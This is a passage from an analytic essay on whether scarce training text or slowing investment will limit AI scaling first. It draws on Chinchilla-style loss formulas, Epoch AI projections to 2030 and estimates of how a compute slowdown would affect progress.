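| Penalty for finite size | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Reduction in loss from a model ten times as large | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Reduction from the same compute if the text could grow too | 0.014 | 0.008 |

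With the 2022 constants, text is already the larger problem, and the bigger model gets only about half the improvement that the same compute would bring if text were plentiful. With the 2024 constants, it gets about nine tenths. Part of the difference comes from rounding. The published exponent for text was 0.28, and using the more exact value of 0.2849 lowers the penalty for finite text from 0.036 to 0.031.

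Even with the 2024 constants, the improvement shrinks as the model grows. A second tenfold increase in size would give about 60% of the improvement available with enough text. A model of unlimited size would perform only as well as a balanced run with about 80 times the compute of the first model.

We can use the same formula to compare scarce text with slower spending. Suppose spending stays on trend and the largest run reaches 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP in the middle of 2029, but the supply of text is fixed. The table shows how many times smaller a run with 20 tokens per parameter could be and still reach the same loss as that run.

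| Effective stock of text | 2024 constants | 2022 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3 times smaller | 11 times smaller |
| 300 trillion tokens | 1.2 times smaller | 2.5 times smaller |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | No loss | No loss |

Slower spending would make the 2029 training run 11 times smaller. Scarce text would shrink it as much only with the lowest estimate of the stock of text and the less accurate constants. With the central estimate, scarce text would delay the trend by about one to seven months. These results are for dense models, and sparse models would run short of text sooner.

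### Why the formula may understate the damage

The calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiments it is based on. The 15-trillion-parameter model would have over 900 times as many parameters as the largest model Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and would be trained on 600 times as much text as they used for any model. It would use about nine million times their largest fixed compute budget.

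Small errors in the constants matter more at that distance. In the 2024 refit, the standard error of the floor, E, is 0.03, more than the two penalties combined. The floor cancels out when estimating the improvement from a larger model, so its error doesn't affect that estimate, but nobody can tell from the fit how close such a model would be to the floor.

The exponents matter more, and the exponent for text has a standard error of 0.02. If the curve still fits at 100 billion tokens, changing the exponent by 0.02 changes the penalty at 300 trillion tokens by about 17%. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that this kind of error grows with the logarithm of the distance from the test runs, and that the curve can shift if the training method or the text changes.

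The amount of text a balanced run needs is also uncertain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) collects published estimates of how the best dataset size grows with compute. On three datasets, DeepSeek's researchers found exponents from 0.42 to 0.55, compared with 0.5 under the square-root rule. A run with 125 times the compute would therefore need 8 to 14 times the text.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats size and text separately. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two sets of training runs. They found that increasing size and text together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest, and that the Chinchilla formula is least accurate when one is large and the other small. They put both penalties inside a single power:

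L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The new formula is the same as the Chinchilla formula when k is 1. When k is below 1, a larger model gains less if its text is scarce, which fits the interaction they found. The new formula cut the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other set.

Xu and colleagues found the same interaction in models that repeated a small collection of text. Both results suggest that a developer with a fixed supply of text would gain less from a larger model than the nine tenths implied by the 2024 constants. The largest model in either study had about 25 billion parameters, so neither study establishes how much less the gain would be at 15 trillion.

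### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible.

| Limit | Supply assumed for 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
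| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing data between chips | Current networks, nine months | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips. To estimate the power needed, it started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by two and longer training by three, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

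The last limit exists because each batch of text must pass through the model's layers in order before the next batch can start, so adding chips cannot remove the delays. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* found that moving data between chips would start to reduce efficiency at a much smaller scale, around 2 × 10^28 FLOP, though larger batches might avoid this. A dense, compute-optimal run would use all the text in the central estimate of the stock at a similar scale, 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP.

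Data was the most uncertain limit. Epoch AI estimated it at 8 × 10^28 FLOP for text alone. This is about three times the 2.7 × 10^28 figure because it is based on 500 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion, and the compute limit grows with the square of the amount of text. The top of the range assumes that images and video can replace text on a huge scale, which nobody has shown.

The following year, Epoch AI projected in *AI in 2030* that the trend would lead to training runs of about 10^29 FLOP, on clusters costing around $200 billion and drawing about 10 gigawatts. It thought that developers might use up public human-written text before 2027, but that synthetic data, images and video would let training continue. It considered investment a key uncertainty.

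Data from 2026 are broadly in line with both projections. If the estimate for Mythos 5 is right, the largest runs need to grow about threefold a year to reach 10^29 FLOP by the middle of 2030, and 3.5-fold to reach 2 × 10^29. Both rates are below the fivefold trend. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring the largest runs to 5 × 10^28 FLOP by then, and the 1.5-fold spending case would bring them to 3 × 10^28.

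The sites under construction are large enough for the next few years of training runs. Colossus 2 could perform about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 8-bit precision and 40% of peak speed. Meta's Hyperion could perform 2.3 × 10^28 once it reaches its planned size in January 2028. A run of that size at a single site would need almost all the text in the central estimate of the stock. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

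Spending has also kept up with projections. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that hyperscaler capex had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, as Epoch AI had projected. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A $200 billion training cluster would be about a quarter of this year's hyperscaler capex, but these figures don't show that any one developer will spend that much on one.

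### Whether money will run short first

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three scenarios for the cost of the largest cluster in 2030. If AI progress disappoints, developers finish what they are building and the cost levels off at $30 billion. If the trend continues, the cost reaches $200 billion. If investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy, it reaches $1 trillion.

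If a $200 billion cluster can train a model with 10^29 FLOP, as in *AI in 2030*, then with the same chips and run length a $30 billion cluster could supply about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP and a $1 trillion cluster about 5 × 10^29. A compute-optimal run on the $30 billion cluster would need about 220 trillion tokens, which is less than the central estimate of the text stock, so money would limit the run before text did. On the $200 billion cluster, text would run short first.

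Spending could also slow even if returns do not disappoint investors. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that when returns are uncertain, investors will pay for a larger cluster and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. They will not commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once. Each tenfold increase in compute also adds about a year between starting a project and releasing a product.

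At fivefold annual growth, compute rises tenfold every 1.4 years. If the delay added a year to each tenfold step, growth would fall to about 2.6-fold a year, close to the case in which runs grow only as fast as new chip capacity. The one-year figure is a best guess, and developers can order the next cluster before they know how the last one performed. Anthropic's long-term contracts suggest that they already do.

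*Slowdown After 2028* combines the arguments about money and data. It calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems grew about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year, between the cluster for GPT-4 in 2022 and the one planned for OpenAI in 2026. It forecasts slower growth after 2028, citing limits on compute, a shortage of text for sparse models, and doubts about how much reinforcement learning can add.

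Money seems more likely than text to be the first limit on growth, but not until 2028 or later. Developers could still take a larger share of the world's chips for a few years. Epoch AI thinks continued growth after that would require an economic transformation.

### How much slower progress would be

A smaller training run matters only if it produces a worse model than a larger one would have. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how a compute slowdown would affect the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that models completed with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months.

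In their model, ability depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, so methods improve more slowly if compute for experiments grows more slowly. Because compute and task length both grew at steady rates in the past, the model implies a simple rule:

growth in task length = c × growth in research compute

Here c is a constant and both growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so growth of 2.2-fold a year is half as fast as growth of fivefold a year. If compute for experiments slowed in the same proportion as compute for the largest runs, task length would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Over three years it would grow about sixfold instead of 35-fold.

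Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date for models to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years, because models would have further to go after the slowdown began.

One check of part of the model used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same methods. Task length rose steadily with compute but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter. Adjusting for this with the Chinchilla formula brought the relationship between task length and compute closer to a straight line. This is an example of what happens when a developer enlarges a model without adding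 text, although two model families are weak evidence about the frontier.

### Better methods and reinforcement learning

The size of the delay depends on whether methods can improve without much more compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies growth in investment, hardware and methods to get about tenfold growth in effective compute each year, which it describes as conservative. Epoch AI's estimates of fivefold growth in training compute and threefold improvement in methods give 15-fold growth each year.

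If spending growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year and methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow 6.7-fold a year. Three years of progress at the current rate would then take 4.3 years. If improvement in methods slowed in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the same progress would take six years.

There is evidence for both assumptions. Some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates how the gain from switching from Kaplan's advice to the Chinchilla rule depends on compute. The gain grows with the compute budget because the two recommendations move further apart. If runs stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop growing too.

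METR's findings at Anthropic suggest otherwise, since progress there sped up without faster growth in training compute. But Anthropic may also have given its researchers more compute for experiments, which would fit Whitfill's model. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI could speed up research on its own methods with no additional hardware, and that there is a good chance a lack of compute would not hold this back. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* instead predicts that shortages of compute for experiments and of real-world data will slow progress.

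Reinforcement learning makes training compute less dependent on human text. *AI in 2030* estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on problems and answers containing only tens of millions of human-provided tokens, from which the model generated trillions. A developer that shifts compute from pretraining to this kind of training can keep enlarging its training runs after it has used up the text on the web. The loss formula cannot show how useful that would be, because it measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it solves tasks.

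A shortage of pretraining text would probably limit gains in mathematics and programming less than gains in broad knowledge. Slower spending would affect both, since reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute.

### How money and data affect each other

Text becomes more valuable to a developer as its compute grows. A developer with 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP and 300 trillion tokens would have ten times the compute that suits that much text. Doubling its text would lower the loss by as much as using nearly 60% more compute under the 2024 constants, or about 80 times as much compute under the 2022 constants.

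Such a run might cost about $90 billion in 2028 if price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year from Grok 4's 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Another 300 trillion good tokens would then be worth about $50 billion to the developer, under the more cautious 2024 constants. Licensing that much text at Reddit's rate would cost $30 billion a year, but nobody has that much more good public text to sell.

Developers can instead use compute to make data. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how much compute a model would need to generate all the text for a successor trained with ten times as much compute as the model itself. The successor would have about 3.2 times as many parameters. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so training the successor would take about 19 operations per token for each of the older model's parameters. The older model needs two operations per parameter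 to write a token, but Epoch AI assumed it would need ten times that to reason at length and write text good enough for its successor. That makes 20 operations, so generating the data would take about as much compute as training on it.

Synthetic data would double the compute needed if it worked as well as human text. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would make up for that in about five months, compared with about ten months at 2.2-fold growth. Epoch AI called the estimate of a doubling very speculative, and later experiments found that rewritten text often helps less than fresh human text. If developers needed several times as much compute to replace the missing text, the delay would be longer at either growth rate.

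Scarce text could also make investors less willing to pay for the next run. The developer in the example has to train a model with 150 trillion parameters because it cannot get more text. With enough text, the same compute could have trained a model with about 47 trillion parameters and a lower loss. The larger model would cost about three times as much to run for each token, so the developer would have to charge more for a worse model or earn less profit from it.

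Slower spending would ease the shortage of text. In the 1.5-fold case, dense, compute-optimal runs would not need as much text as the central estimate of the stock until 2030, giving researchers two more years to find methods that use less text. But researchers would have less compute to test them, and the most effective methods so far, such as training several large models on the same text, use a lot of compute.
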